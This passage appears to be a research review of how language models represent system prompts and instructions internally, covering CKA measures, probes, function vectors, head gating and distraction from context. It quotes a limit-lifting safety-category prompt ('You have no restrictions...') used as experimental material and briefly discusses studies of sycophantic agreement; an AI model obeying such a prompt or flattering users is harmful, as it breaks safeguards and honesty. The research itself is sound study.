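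A probe can also succeed by picking up features of the prompt that predict the label. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models a system prompt and a user message that contradicted each other, for instance by asking for JSON and for plain prose. A probe predicted which instruction Llama-3.1-8B would follow with 97% accuracy, averaged over the two outcomes. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of each instruction and which one was in the system prompt reached 80%. The activations added 17 points over that baseline, compared with 47 over guessing. *The System Prompt Illusion* has no comparable baseline, so its probe result is safest to read as evidence that the model encodes which prompt it received.

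### Safety prompts with nothing to refuse

Usama and Chang conclude that safety prompts act as late-stage filters, and that this explains why users can so often get around them. But the 100 queries were general, covering factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions. An order to refuse requests about violence doesn't apply when the user asks for a poem, whereas a grumpy persona applies to every query. A safety prompt that worked exactly as intended would leave most of these answers unchanged, so high CKA would be the expected result. Testing the conclusion would require measuring CKA on harmful requests.

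The same caution applies to the collapsed lung example. None of the 20 prompts instructs the model to concentrate on one part of its input, so the penetration figures don't show how much a narrow radiology instruction would change the activations. Even a low figure for such an instruction wouldn't rule out that the model had lost the finding, because CKA compares the arrangement of all the tokens together, and losing a finding that occupies only a few tokens could leave the score almost unchanged.

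One of the four prompts in the safety category was permissive: "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." Across layers, its CKA values correlated with those of the restrictive prompts at an average of 0.997 in the smaller models and 0.998 in the two largest. Usama and Chang infer that restrictive and permissive instructions use the same computational pathways. But a CKA profile has only one number per layer, which measures how much the activations change, not in which direction. Two prompts could push the activations in opposite directions and produce the same profile, much as reversing the three tokens in the earlier example left CKA at 1. The profiles of any two prompts with weak effects may also correlate this highly. Comparing the safety profile with that of "You are an AI" would help to test that possibility.

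For each instruction, Yang, Chan and colleagues also computed a direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. In the early layers, the directions under the honest and lying instructions were nearly parallel. They began to diverge at about layer 9 of 32 and were almost opposite by the late layers. A profile of CKA values could easily fail to show this change.

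### Where other studies find the instruction taking effect

Penetration counts the changed layers but doesn't identify where the model starts to use an instruction. Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, looked for that point in three Llama models with one to eight billion parameters. One of their prompts lists "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange" and then asks for the value of one field. They replaced the activations at the requested field's name with those from a prompt that asked for the other field. This usually switched the answer in the early layers but rarely did beyond a certain layer, which they call the onset. Replacing the activations at the prompt's last token had almost no effect before the onset and began to have one shortly after it.

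This is probably because other tokens have already picked up the instruction by then, so its own tokens no longer matter. The onset varied with the task and the model, but stayed at a similar depth when the task took two steps instead of one. These instructions came at the end of an ordinary prompt and the answers were one word long, so the result may not apply directly to system prompts.

Studies of system prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, mostly point to a band from just before a third of the way through to somewhat past the middle:

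- Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, trained probes to predict which of two conflicting instructions the model would obey. Their performance rose sharply in the early layers and levelled off around layer 10. Zeng reports no baseline built from the type of conflict, so part of that early signal may simply identify the prompt.
- According to *Steering at the Source* (2026), the direction that represents a persona changes abruptly at layer 14 and then stays stable.
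- Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, found that layers 9 to 20 were the most effective place to transplant a persona.

The pattern is similar in a smaller model. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) changed one word of the system prompt in Llama 3.2 1B, for example from "good student" to "bad student". The MLP blocks in layers 1 to 3 and the attention in layers 9 to 11 had the largest effects on the model's multiple-choice answers. They conclude that the early MLP blocks process the meaning of the persona word and the middle attention layers pass this on. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) likewise find that models form a representation of the task in early layers, and that this representation determines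 which pathways later layers use.

Measures of the amount of change give less consistent results. Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that the difference between two prompts grows almost steadily with depth. In Usama and Chang's data, CKA falls most steeply in the first 6% of the network in Mistral-7B and InternLM-2.5-7B, but in the last 6% in Gemma-2, OLMo-2 and several others. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the Llama studies. A model may select which instruction to follow at layer 10, and the effects may keep accumulating as later layers add to the residual stream. The layer with the largest change is therefore a poor guide to where the instruction takes effect.

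The transplant experiment shows that internal similarity can predict behaviour poorly. Sun and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the persona of a terse nurse, then replaced its stored keys and values with those from a run as an anxious programming student. Replacing layers 1 to 8 made the values in those layers closely resemble the student's, but the answers contained none of the student's typical phrases. Replacing layers 9 to 20 produced about 15 such phrases per 100 words, in reasonably varied text. Replacing layers 21 to 31 produced about 10, but the text became very repetitive. The experiment used only one pair of personas and ten answers per condition. The transplanted values also came partly from text the model had written as the student, which may have carried some of those phrases across.

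A system prompt can also influence the answer while the model is writing it, a stage that CKA on the query's tokens doesn't capture. In *As X, Do Y*, Xu (2026) gave Gemma-2-2B personas several sentences long, such as an engineer or a doctor, and checked its answers for words typical of each persona. At least one such word appeared in 16 of 24 answers. When Xu subtracted the persona's estimated effect from the activations at the last token of the prompt, the number of answers with such words fell only to 15. Deleting the persona text reduced it to one. The model evidently kept attending to the persona text as it wrote, so a safety prompt that barely alters the query's activations could still shape the answer in the same way.

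## Which attention heads carry the task, and which let distractions in?

Only attention heads move information between token positions, so an instruction can affect the answer only through them. Some heads may carry the task to the position where the model is writing, while others carry information from irrelevant words. Researchers have looked for both kinds by removing, replacing and rescaling the outputs of individual heads.

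### Function vectors

Much of this work began with tasks that a prompt specifies by example. Given the pairs "hot, cold" and "big, small" and then the word "fast", a model usually continues with "slow", although the prompt never mentions opposites. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that carry the rule from the examples to the last token. Their method has four steps:

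1. Run the model on many prompts that give examples of one task, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer follow a rule. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Repeat this for every head, average the results over many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest effects.
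4. Add together the kept heads' averages for one task. The sum is that task's function vector.

In symbols, with āₕ(t) for the average output of head h on task t:

effect of h = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, h's output set to āₕ(t)) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

function vector for t = Σ āₕ(t), summed over the kept heads

Todd and colleagues selected 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. They gave each model a word with no examples and added the function vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network. Across six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. They tested only words that the model got right when it had ten examples, so these figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector could trigger. Adding the average of the whole residual stream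 at that layer gave GPT-J an accuracy of only 9.5%, so selecting heads made a large difference.

The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued "When I think of x, I usually", with a test word in place of x, it never produced the word's opposite without the vector but did so 61.1% of the time with it. Function vectors had much less effect when Todd and colleagues added them in late layers, which suggests that the vectors trigger later computation instead of containing the answer.

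*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) studies how one set of examples specifies a task. It extracts a separate vector from each prompt, because averaging over many prompts could hide differences between them.

### Instructions use partly different heads

An instruction such as "Provide a detailed work-up of the nodule" may act through different heads than a set of examples does. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended the method to written instructions for 50 simple tasks. In place of shuffled examples, they used text that didn't describe the task but was about as long and as probable as the instruction: unrelated tokens, Wikipedia passages or instructions for other tasks. The resulting vectors raised accuracy on bare inputs from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

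They then compared the 20 most important heads for instructions with the 20 most important for examples. The two lists shared seven heads in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, and four in both versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the heads differ, but the overlap is far above chance. These models have 672 and 1,024 heads, so two random lists of 20 would share less than one head on average.

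Instructions also act through more heads than examples do, each with a smaller effect. In these four models, the average effect of the top 20 heads was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large for examples as for instructions. The median effect across all heads was tiny, but roughly two to six times as large for instructions as for examples. A list of 20 heads therefore probably misses more of the effect of instructions than of examples.

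Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, using heads selected with one kind of prompt and activations from the other. Heads selected with instructions usually worked better with activations from examples than heads selected with examples did with activations from instructions. The researchers suggest that models are more fundamentally suited to learning by example, and that following instructions draws on heads that play a minor role in learning by example. This fits the training results for OLMo 2 7B, where vectors from examples worked at every stage, while those from instructions became more effective after training on sample answers and again after training on data about which of two answers is preferred.

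Adding both vectors at once usually raised accuracy more than adding either alone. The two vectors may carry different information, but some of the gain comes from the stronger intervention, since in some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well.

These tasks have very short answers, so they are a limited guide to a radiology report. Some require the model to disregard part of its input, such as picking the animal out of a list of five words. But Davidson and colleagues selected heads by their average effect over all the tasks, so the results don't show whether disregarding words depends on particular heads.

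### Causal Head Gating

Scoring heads one at a time can miss a head whose effect depends on others. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) fits a gate for every head at once. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies one head's output, so 1 leaves the head unchanged and 0 removes it. The method adjusts only these added gates, not the model's weights, to make the right text as probable as possible.

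A gate could end up near 1 because the task needs the head, or because the head makes no difference and nothing pushed the gate down. To separate these cases, Nam and colleagues add a second term:

loss = −Σ log P(right text) − λ Σ log(g / (1 − g))

Here g is a head's gate, and the second sum runs over all heads. The researchers keep this term small enough that task accuracy still dominates. They first fit the gates with λ = 0, then continue from that point twice. A positive λ pushes the gates towards 1 and gives a value G⁺ for each head, while a negative λ pushes them towards 0 and gives G⁻. If a head doesn't matter to the task, its gate moves with both pushes, whereas the gate of a head that matters resists one of them.

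| Class | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score | Effect of removing the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | G⁻ | Performance falls |
| Interfering | low | low | 1 − G⁺ | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | high | low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) | Little change |

For example, a head with G⁺ = 0.9 and G⁻ = 0.2 scores 0.2 for facilitation, 0.1 for interference and 0.72 for irrelevance. Switching off heads in order of each score changed performance in the predicted direction.

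In four Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters, about 63% of heads were irrelevant to a set of syntax tasks and 26% facilitated them, counting scores of at least 0.5. For mathematics, 39% were irrelevant and 53% facilitated the tasks. When Nam and colleagues repeated each fit ten times from different random seeds, these proportions were stable, but the heads in each category changed. Only 0.7 to 1.5% of heads facilitated syntax in every fit, compared with 18 to 38% for mathematics. Across all the tasks, 84% of heads facilitated or interfered in at least one fit.

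They conclude that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. Some of the variation could come from the fitting procedure instead. Either way, a single fit can't establish that a particular head is the one that handles syntax, or that a head labelled irrelevant never contributes.

A contrastive version of the method gives the result most relevant to instructions. Nam and colleagues wrote six tasks in two formats, one with ten examples and the other with a written instruction and one example. On five of the tasks, they fitted a single set of gates to preserve performance in one format and destroy it in the other, then tested the gates on the sixth. In Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, accuracy on the sixth task collapsed in the format where the gates were meant to destroy performance, but usually stayed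 well above zero in the other.

The separation was incomplete. Accuracy at forming plurals started at 98% in both formats. Gates meant to preserve learning by example lowered it to 92% with ten examples and to zero with an instruction. Gates meant to preserve instruction-following lowered it to zero with ten examples and to 21% with an instruction. Across the six tasks, performance in the preserved format held up well on four for examples and three for instructions. On the other tasks, the gates probably removed heads that both formats need to carry out the task itself. The instruction format also included an example, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate instructions. Still, this experiment and the comparison of function vectors used different methods, and both indicate that following an instruction and learning from examples depend on partly separate heads.

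### Words that leak in from the context

Besides leaving out relevant content, such as the collapsed lung, a model can let irrelevant content into its answer. If a statement that Japan is in Asia comes before a question about which continent Greece is on, the word "Asia" becomes more probable as the answer. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this contextual entrainment, meaning that a model gives a higher score to almost any token that has already appeared in its context. They found it in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, even when the context was one random word such as "Promotion".

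The context multiplied the intruding word's probability by 10 to 100, but the result was often still small because the word typically started with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, so meaning also matters. Some of the influence is useful. For example, Llama 3.1 8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football", but a preceding sentence about Russian steered it towards "Spanish".

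To find the responsible heads in Llama 3.1 8B, Niu and colleagues trained an on-off switch for each of its 1,024 heads. The training rewarded increasing the right answer's lead over the intruding word and penalised switching off many heads. For questions about capital cities, it selected 36 heads. The table gives the intruding word's average rank among all the tokens the model could produce next.

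| | No distracting context | Distracting context |
|---|---|---|
| All heads on | 1,757 | 38 |
| 36 heads off | 1,707 | 1,290 |

Switching off the heads removed most of the effect. But the right answer ranked first in all four conditions, so in this test entrainment had narrowed the gap between the intruding word and the right answer without changing which came first. Switching the heads off lowered accuracy on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation by at most about three percentage points. However, the same heads might help a model report a fact stated in the prompt, such as a collapsed lung, which none of these tasks asks it to do.

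*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) showed that context can change the answers too. Liu and Chu placed a true but unhelpful sentence before a factual question, such as a sentence about Paris before a question about Tokyo. Accuracy fell from 79.4% to 44.7% in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 79.2% to 73.0% in the instruction-tuned version. It didn't fall at all in the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B. Training a model to follow instructions seems to reduce this kind of distraction considerably, though the tuned models still did much worse when the sentence stated a falsehood about the subject of the question.

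The two studies differ on how general these heads are. Niu and colleagues found a different set for each type of fact, from 30 heads for national languages to 110 for the makers of products, and concluded that the heads are specific to the task. Liu and Chu looked for heads shared by at least half of their 16 fact types and found such a core, 2 to 4% of all heads, in each of the six models they examined. Putting a sentence in the prompt normally made each of its tokens about 7.5 times as likely to come next, but only about 3 times as likely with the shared heads turned off. Removing the same number of random heads changed almost nothing, while removing the heads found for each fact type eliminated the effect. Entrainment thus appears to depend on both a shared core and heads specific to the fact type.

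Switching off the common heads raised average accuracy from 60.7% to 64.5% when a distracting sentence was present, but lowered it by 2.3 points when there was none. Liu and Chu also measured entrainment in 20 models of different sizes and found that it weakens only slowly as models get larger. In the Qwen3 family, the rise in log-probability per token was 3.91 at 0.6 billion parameters and 3.35 at 32 billion.

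In the radiology tests, the prompt contained the words for the collapsed lung, so entrainment should have made GPT-4o more likely to use them in its answer. Yet GPT-4o never used them under the strict instruction, so whatever kept the finding out of the answer must have outweighed the effect of entrainment.

### The Stroop task

In the Stroop task, people see the names of colours printed in ink of other colours and have to name the ink colour. Reading the word is the more practised response, so they have to suppress it. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, gave the task to language models and found that the models failed as the lists of words grew longer.

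Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw* gives figures from the 2026 journal version. When naming the ink color of words that didn't match their ink, GPT-4o was 91% accurate with five words, 57% with ten and 15% with 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to 20 words but fell to 24% at 40. When lists mixed matching and mismatched words, accuracy on the mismatched ones fell to nearly zero. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 gave similar results. Accuracy stayed excellent when every word matched its ink, and the models could read the words almost perfectly.

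Patel and colleagues conclude that transformer attention lacks executive control, the ability to resolve conflicts between a task and a stronger habit. The behaviour fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it. When each colour word matches its ink, a model can answer correctly by reading the words, so high accuracy on matching lists doesn't show that it could identify 40 ink colours in an image. Rows of coloured Xs would test that directly. Patel and colleagues also use "attention" in two senses. Their experiment measured answers, and a failure of attention in the psychological sense need not come from the attention heads.

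Text-only tests don't depend on a model's ability to see colours. In *CogBattery* (2026), model accuracy fell from 92.6% on matching items to 55.5% on mismatched ones, while people's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. On mismatched items, the models answered with the distracting word 37.6% of the time and people did so 4.2% of the time. Entrainment would produce this pattern, though the answers alone can't show that it's the cause. Models with at least 27 billion parameters had much less trouble. None of those nine models wrongly responded in a go/no-go test, which requires withholding a response to certain items, while people did so 21.4% of the time. That result would be unexpected if the models were generally unable to suppress responses.

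*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) used another classic test, in which the correct response depends on the middle letter of a string such as BBCBB. Models were almost perfect when the surrounding letters called for the same response, but were correct only about 40 to 60% of the time when they called for the other one, roughly what guessing would give with two possible responses. A model that always followed the surrounding letters would have scored near zero in those cases, so distraction alone doesn't explain the result. The models may also have had trouble picking out the middle letter, because a tokenizer can merge neighbouring letters into one token.

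### When does a head "do" something?

It's tempting to label heads by their apparent function, as a "task head" or a "distraction head". Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested how much evidence such labels need. The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on simple questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. Quirke separates four properties that researchers often treat as one:

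- **Necessity:** removing the head harms one type of question more than the others.
- **Decodability:** a probe can read the type of question, or the operation it requires, from the head's output.
- **Same-prompt repair:** after removal, restoring the head's original output at some positions undoes the harm.
- **Cross-prompt transfer:** moving the head's output from a prompt that requires addition into one that requires subtraction makes the model add.

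The transfer test needs controls, because moving any activation between prompts can shift the scores. Quirke also moved outputs between prompts that required the same operation, and between prompts that had the same answer but required different operations. If these controls have as much effect as the main transfer, the head's output carries something other than the operation.

One head in the first layer of Qwen carried general information about the prompt, not the arithmetic operation it required. Removing this head and four others harmed questions about clock times far more than any other type, which suggested that it handled time arithmetic. Restoring its output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the harm from removing it, compared with 6% at the answer's tokens. Moving its output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt made the addition answer about 3.4 times as probable,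 but the equivalent patch between prompts that required the same operation had a slightly larger effect, about 3.8 times.

Other candidates failed in different ways. The last column below gives the change in the log-probability of the answer the source operation would produce.

| Model and task | Head | Harm repaired at prompt tokens | Effect of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, digits | Layer 0, head 5 | 100% | +0.001 |
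| Llama, comparison | Layer 8, head 11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparison | Layer 6, head 4 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | Layer 25, head 12 | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparison | Layer 8, head 1 | 95% | Matched by controls |

A head in layer 23 of Qwen mattered almost entirely while the model was producing the answer. It seemed specific to arithmetic, but in a larger test, removing it made 9.2% of arithmetic answers wrong and did about as much damage to questions about times.

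A failed transfer is informative only if the method can detect a successful one. Quirke checked this with a function vector for a comparison task in Qwen. The vector raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but the rate stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison. So the method can detect a vector that supplies a missing task, but this check doesn't show that it would detect a head whose output can override a task stated in the prompt. Quirke therefore doesn't claim that these models lack transferable operations. The full transfer test also covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and question type, and it didn't look for operations in MLP blocks.

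Function vectors can override a stated task. When Todd and colleagues prompted GPT-J with "The word x can be understood as a synonym for" and added the antonym vector, the model still gave an antonym 52.7% of the time. GPT-J was not trained to follow instructions, so it may be easier to override than Qwen.

Function vectors have the strongest support of the mechanisms above by Quirke's standard, because they carry a task into new prompts, though each vector is a sum over many heads. Removing entrainment heads shows that they contribute to repetition, but not that they distinguish relevant from irrelevant words. Claims about heads that respond to forbidden concepts, or that route a request towards refusal, need the same scrutiny.

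To test whether certain heads carry the restriction "write only about the nodule", a researcher could copy those heads' outputs from a narrow run into an open one. If they do carry it, the answer should leave out the collapsed lung but describe the nodule as before. Copying outputs from an open run on a different radiology text should not remove the collapsed lung. Because instructions act through many heads, the researcher would probably have to copy the outputs of a large group together, and a failure with one head would be only weak evidence that it plays no part.

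## Do instructions change how the input is read, or only how the answer is produced?

An instruction could redirect attention heads while the model processes the input, while it writes the answer, or both. Waldis and colleagues tested this and concluded that instructions mainly affect how the model writes the answer.

Waldis and colleagues borrow two terms from psychology, processing and production. When people see a question before a text, it seems to guide both what they attend to as they read (processing) and how they respond afterwards (production). For a language model, Waldis and colleagues treat activations at the input's tokens as processing and activations at the answer's tokens as production. This split is by position in the text, not by layer, and it is approximate because the upper layers at the input tokens may already be preparing the answer.

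### Five yes-or-no judgments

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on five kinds of judgment:

| Task | What the model judges | Example that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Grammar | "The patient care for Adam." |
| StereoSet | Whether a text contains a stereotype | A text without one |
| oLMpics | Whether a text is coherent | "It was really manly, it was really unmanly." |
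| EWOK | Plausibility | Ali is 35 years older than Wei and is Wei's child |
| ToM | Whether the last sentence fits the story | A banana moved to a basket is said to be in a cupboard |

The researchers put the instruction before or after the input, or replaced it with four labelled examples. At each layer, they averaged the vectors over the input tokens and trained a linear probe to predict the correct judgment, then did the same for the output tokens. The models' own answers were right about 66% of the time with the instruction first and 63% with it last, compared with about 50% for guessing.

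The instruction-last prompt is a useful baseline because causal masking makes the model process the input without access to the instruction. If that access improved processing, probes at the input tokens should be more accurate when the instruction comes first. But their accuracy hardly changed, varying by at most 0.7 points either way across the three prompts, compared with 2.2 points at the output tokens.

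The input-token probes gave largely consistent predictions for the same items under all three prompts, but the answers varied much more. The two prompts with an instruction produced the same answer for 77% of items, but each matched the examples-only prompt on only about 60%. Random guessing between two answers would match on 50%.

To relate probe accuracy to the accuracy of the answers, Waldis and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings of the same cases:

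τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

Across models, tasks and prompts, τ was 0.62 for the output tokens and −0.15 for the input tokens. Ignoring ties, this means that the two rankings agree on 81% of pairs for the output tokens and about 42% for the input tokens. When the researchers compared individual items within each task, τ for the input tokens was positive in all five, so the negative overall figure doesn't mean that models answer worse when they encode more. The overall figure mixes tasks, and a property that is easy to read from the input may still be hard for the model to report.

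The 0.62 may be partly an artifact of the method. The output probe agreed with the model's answer most often in the early layers, where a vector holds little more than the identity of its own token. If the vectors came from the answer word itself, the probe could have matched the answers by detecting whether that word was "yes" or "no", which wouldn't show how the model reached them.

### Hiding the instruction

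Waldis and colleagues tested the same idea causally by blocking attention to an instruction placed before the input. When they hid the instruction from every later token, answer accuracy fell by 58.0 points, while the probe's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points at the input tokens and 3.0 at the output tokens. When they hid it from the input tokens only, so that the model could still attend to it when answering, answer accuracy fell by 4.0 points and the probe's accuracy at the input tokens again fell by 0.8.

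The two 0.8-point drops amount to a single measurement, because both versions prevent the instruction from affecting the input tokens, and nothing later in the prompt can affect them either.

The drop of 58.0 points is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model without access to its instruction has nothing telling it to judge grammar or to answer "yes" or "no", so it will fail whatever it has encoded. Accuracy falls from about 66% to about 8%. If the model had kept answering "yes" or "no" but lost all ability to judge, accuracy would have fallen by only about 16 points, so most of the drop must come from answers in the wrong form. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat 58.0 as an upper bound. A cleaner test would hide the words that name the property and leave "answer only with yes or no" visible.

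The drop of 4.0 points is more informative, since the model could still attend to the whole instruction when it answered. A small drop suggests that the model gained little from having the instruction available while it processed the input. The blocking method can detect larger effects of this kind. When Ok and Lee stopped the answer options in a reading test from attending to the passage that preceded them, average accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%. They blocked content rather than an instruction, so their result doesn't contradict the smaller drop.

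### Grammar is an exception

The effect varied widely between tasks around the average of 4.0 points. Hiding the instruction from the input tokens lowered accuracy by 13.0 points on grammar and raised it by 6.0 points on the stories about who put what where. It made little difference on coherence and plausibility.

On grammar, the probe at the input tokens lost at most 2.0 points, yet the model's answers depended on whether the instruction was visible during processing. The instruction may have changed something at the input tokens that the probe wasn't trained to detect, or the input tokens may have relayed the instruction itself to the answer. The improvement on the stories is also a behavioural effect of what happens during processing, though in this case the processing was harmful. "Instructions shape production" is therefore too simple a summary for these two tasks.

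The item-by-item correlations between probe and answer also differ between tasks:

| Task | τ at input tokens | τ at output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| EWOK (plausibility) | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| StereoSet (stereotypes) | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| BLiMP (grammar) | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| oLMpics (coherence) | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| ToM (stories) | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The output tokens predict the answers better in every task, but by the smallest margins on grammar and the stories.

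### Asking about the letter "a"

In the main experiments, Waldis and colleagues trained each probe to detect the property that the instruction asked about. A test in the appendix is more relevant to off-task signals. They asked the models whether a text contained the letter "a" a certain number of times, but still trained the probes on grammar, plausibility and the other original properties, which were now off-task. Compared with the normal instruction, probe accuracy fell by 2.0 points at the input tokens and by 10.0 points at the output tokens.

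This suggests that a model processing a text for one purpose still encodes properties that matter only for another, and that these properties are harder to recover at the point where it answers. How much harder depends on the probe's initial accuracy. If guessing is right 50% of the time, a 10-point drop would remove 40% of the margin over guessing for a probe that started at 75%, and two thirds for one that started at 65%.

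The drop at the output tokens may also have a less interesting explanation. Under the normal instruction, the answer word carries information about grammar because the model's answers are right about two thirds of the time. The answer word is about letters when the model is asked the letter question, so a probe that relied on it would lose accuracy even if the model had carried the grammar information forward unchanged. Probing the last token of the prompt, before any answer word exists, would avoid this problem.

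The 2.0-point drop at the input tokens is small but larger than the 0.8 points lost when the instruction was hidden altogether. An irrelevant question might therefore displace a little of the off-task information, but a difference of 1.2 points is too small to support a much stronger conclusion.

In the appendix, Waldis and colleagues also swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", which lowered answer accuracy by up to 20.9 points. They also asked for "apple" and "banana" in place of "yes" and "no". These changes had only a minor effect on the probe results at either position, so a model can evidently keep a judgment in its activations and still answer with the wrong word.

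### Larger models and instruction tuning

Larger models encode more information at both the input and output tokens, but the increase is greater at the output. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to the largest (32 billion), the measured information rose by 30% at the input and 46% at the output. For OLMo 2, the increases from 1 to 32 billion parameters were 20% at the input and 30% at the output.

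Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions, had even less effect on how the model represents the input tokens. Waldis and colleagues found that probes of these tokens gave nearly identical results in base and tuned models, while the tuned models held much more information at the output tokens. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, that a model acquires its knowledge in its initial training and that later training mostly teaches it how to respond.

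*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested the hypothesis by comparing six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions (post-training includes instruction tuning and any later stages). The models judged whether German texts were written by people or by AI. Probes of the models' activations separated the two kinds well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' answers were often close to chance or ordered the texts the wrong way round, and post-training lowered their d′ by another 0.34 on average. However, classifiers that only counted words did as well as the probes, so although the activations contained information that distinguished the texts, the models had not necessarily worked out who wrote them.

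The other main test used negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes recovered the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly, and post-training corrected them. To locate the correction, Laubrock copied activations between the base and post-trained versions of four models. By the middle layers, copying activations at the positions after the statement transferred the improvement. In earlier layers, activations at the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one model.

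This mostly supports Waldis and colleagues, though post-training also changes some of what happens at the input. Producing the answer also shouldn't be equated with the last layers, because in the two models where Laubrock traced the authorship change, the responsible weights were in the early layers. From mid-depth on, however, the effect travelled through positions after the text.

Training can easily change a model's answers while leaving its encoding of the input mostly unchanged. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news articles. The labelled examples improved the model's answers on newspaper and textbook texts but reversed them on chat messages. Probe results at the text's own tokens changed little.

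Other comparisons of base and post-trained models find that post-training changes some representations more than others. According to *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), factual representations from the base model still work when researchers copy them into the post-trained model, but post-training also creates new ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction for truthfulness stays similar while the direction for refusal changes.

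*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) concludes that post-training leaves answer retrieval in the same model almost unchanged but strengthens early heads that carry an opinion stated in the prompt. The average effect of the ten strongest of these heads rose from 0.051 before post-training to 0.116 after it, but this exaggerates the growth because the heads were chosen for being strong afterwards. Across the early heads as a group, a slope of 1.33 suggests an increase of about a third. Even this smaller increase means that post-training changed how content moves through the network, not just how the model words it.

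Instruction tuning also appears to change how models process the input itself. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) compared how base and instruction-tuned models handle repeated items and found that tuning shifts them from automatic to more controlled processing of the repetition. A probe for sentence plausibility would not detect such a shift.

### What an average can hide

Waldis and colleagues average the vectors over all the input tokens before probing them. This loses little information in a six-word sentence. But in a 400-token radiology text, if only the vectors for the four tokens of one finding changed, the average would move just 1% as far as they did.

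Instructions can cause local changes in how the input is read. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, asked Llama 3.3 70B to pick an item from a list, such as the musical instrument among "Printer, Highlighter, Ukulele". It was right 99.3% of the time whether the question came before or after the list, but its method changed. When the question came last, certain attention heads searched the list from the final tokens. When the question came first, the model marked each item as a match or not while processing it, and later relied mainly on those marks.

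To erase the marks, the researchers replaced each item's vectors, at every layer, with vectors for the same word in a neutral text. On questions the model had answered correctly, accuracy fell to 46.1% when the question came first but only to 96.1% when it came last. The replacement also removed other context, but it did so in both orders, so the loss of the marks probably caused the difference. When the researchers transplanted a mark to a different item, the model tended to choose that item if they also applied a second patch at the final tokens in the early to middle layers.

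So an instruction can determine the answer by changing the model's representations of the input tokens. This is compatible with the stable probe results, because the model adds a mark without losing the word's meaning. Similarly, an instruction to work up the nodule could lead the model to mark the nodule's tokens as relevant and leave the collapsed lung encoded but unmarked.

If researchers train a new probe for each prompt, the probes can also be equally accurate under two prompts even when the information has changed direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) therefore compared the directions themselves in Llama 3.1 8B. One prompt was a bare statement, and the other put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the directions that separated true from false under the two prompts were almost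 at right angles in the early and middle layers.

But the probes read the last token, which in the second prompt was the colon after "Answer". When Poulis and colleagues kept the question, removed the answer cue and probed the statement's full stop, the direction was close to the one without any instruction. The large change therefore arose where the model was about to answer, as Waldis and colleagues would predict. Some of it was unrelated to the question, since the meaningless prefix "Green table running bright." also shifted the direction when "Answer:" followed the statement, though by less.

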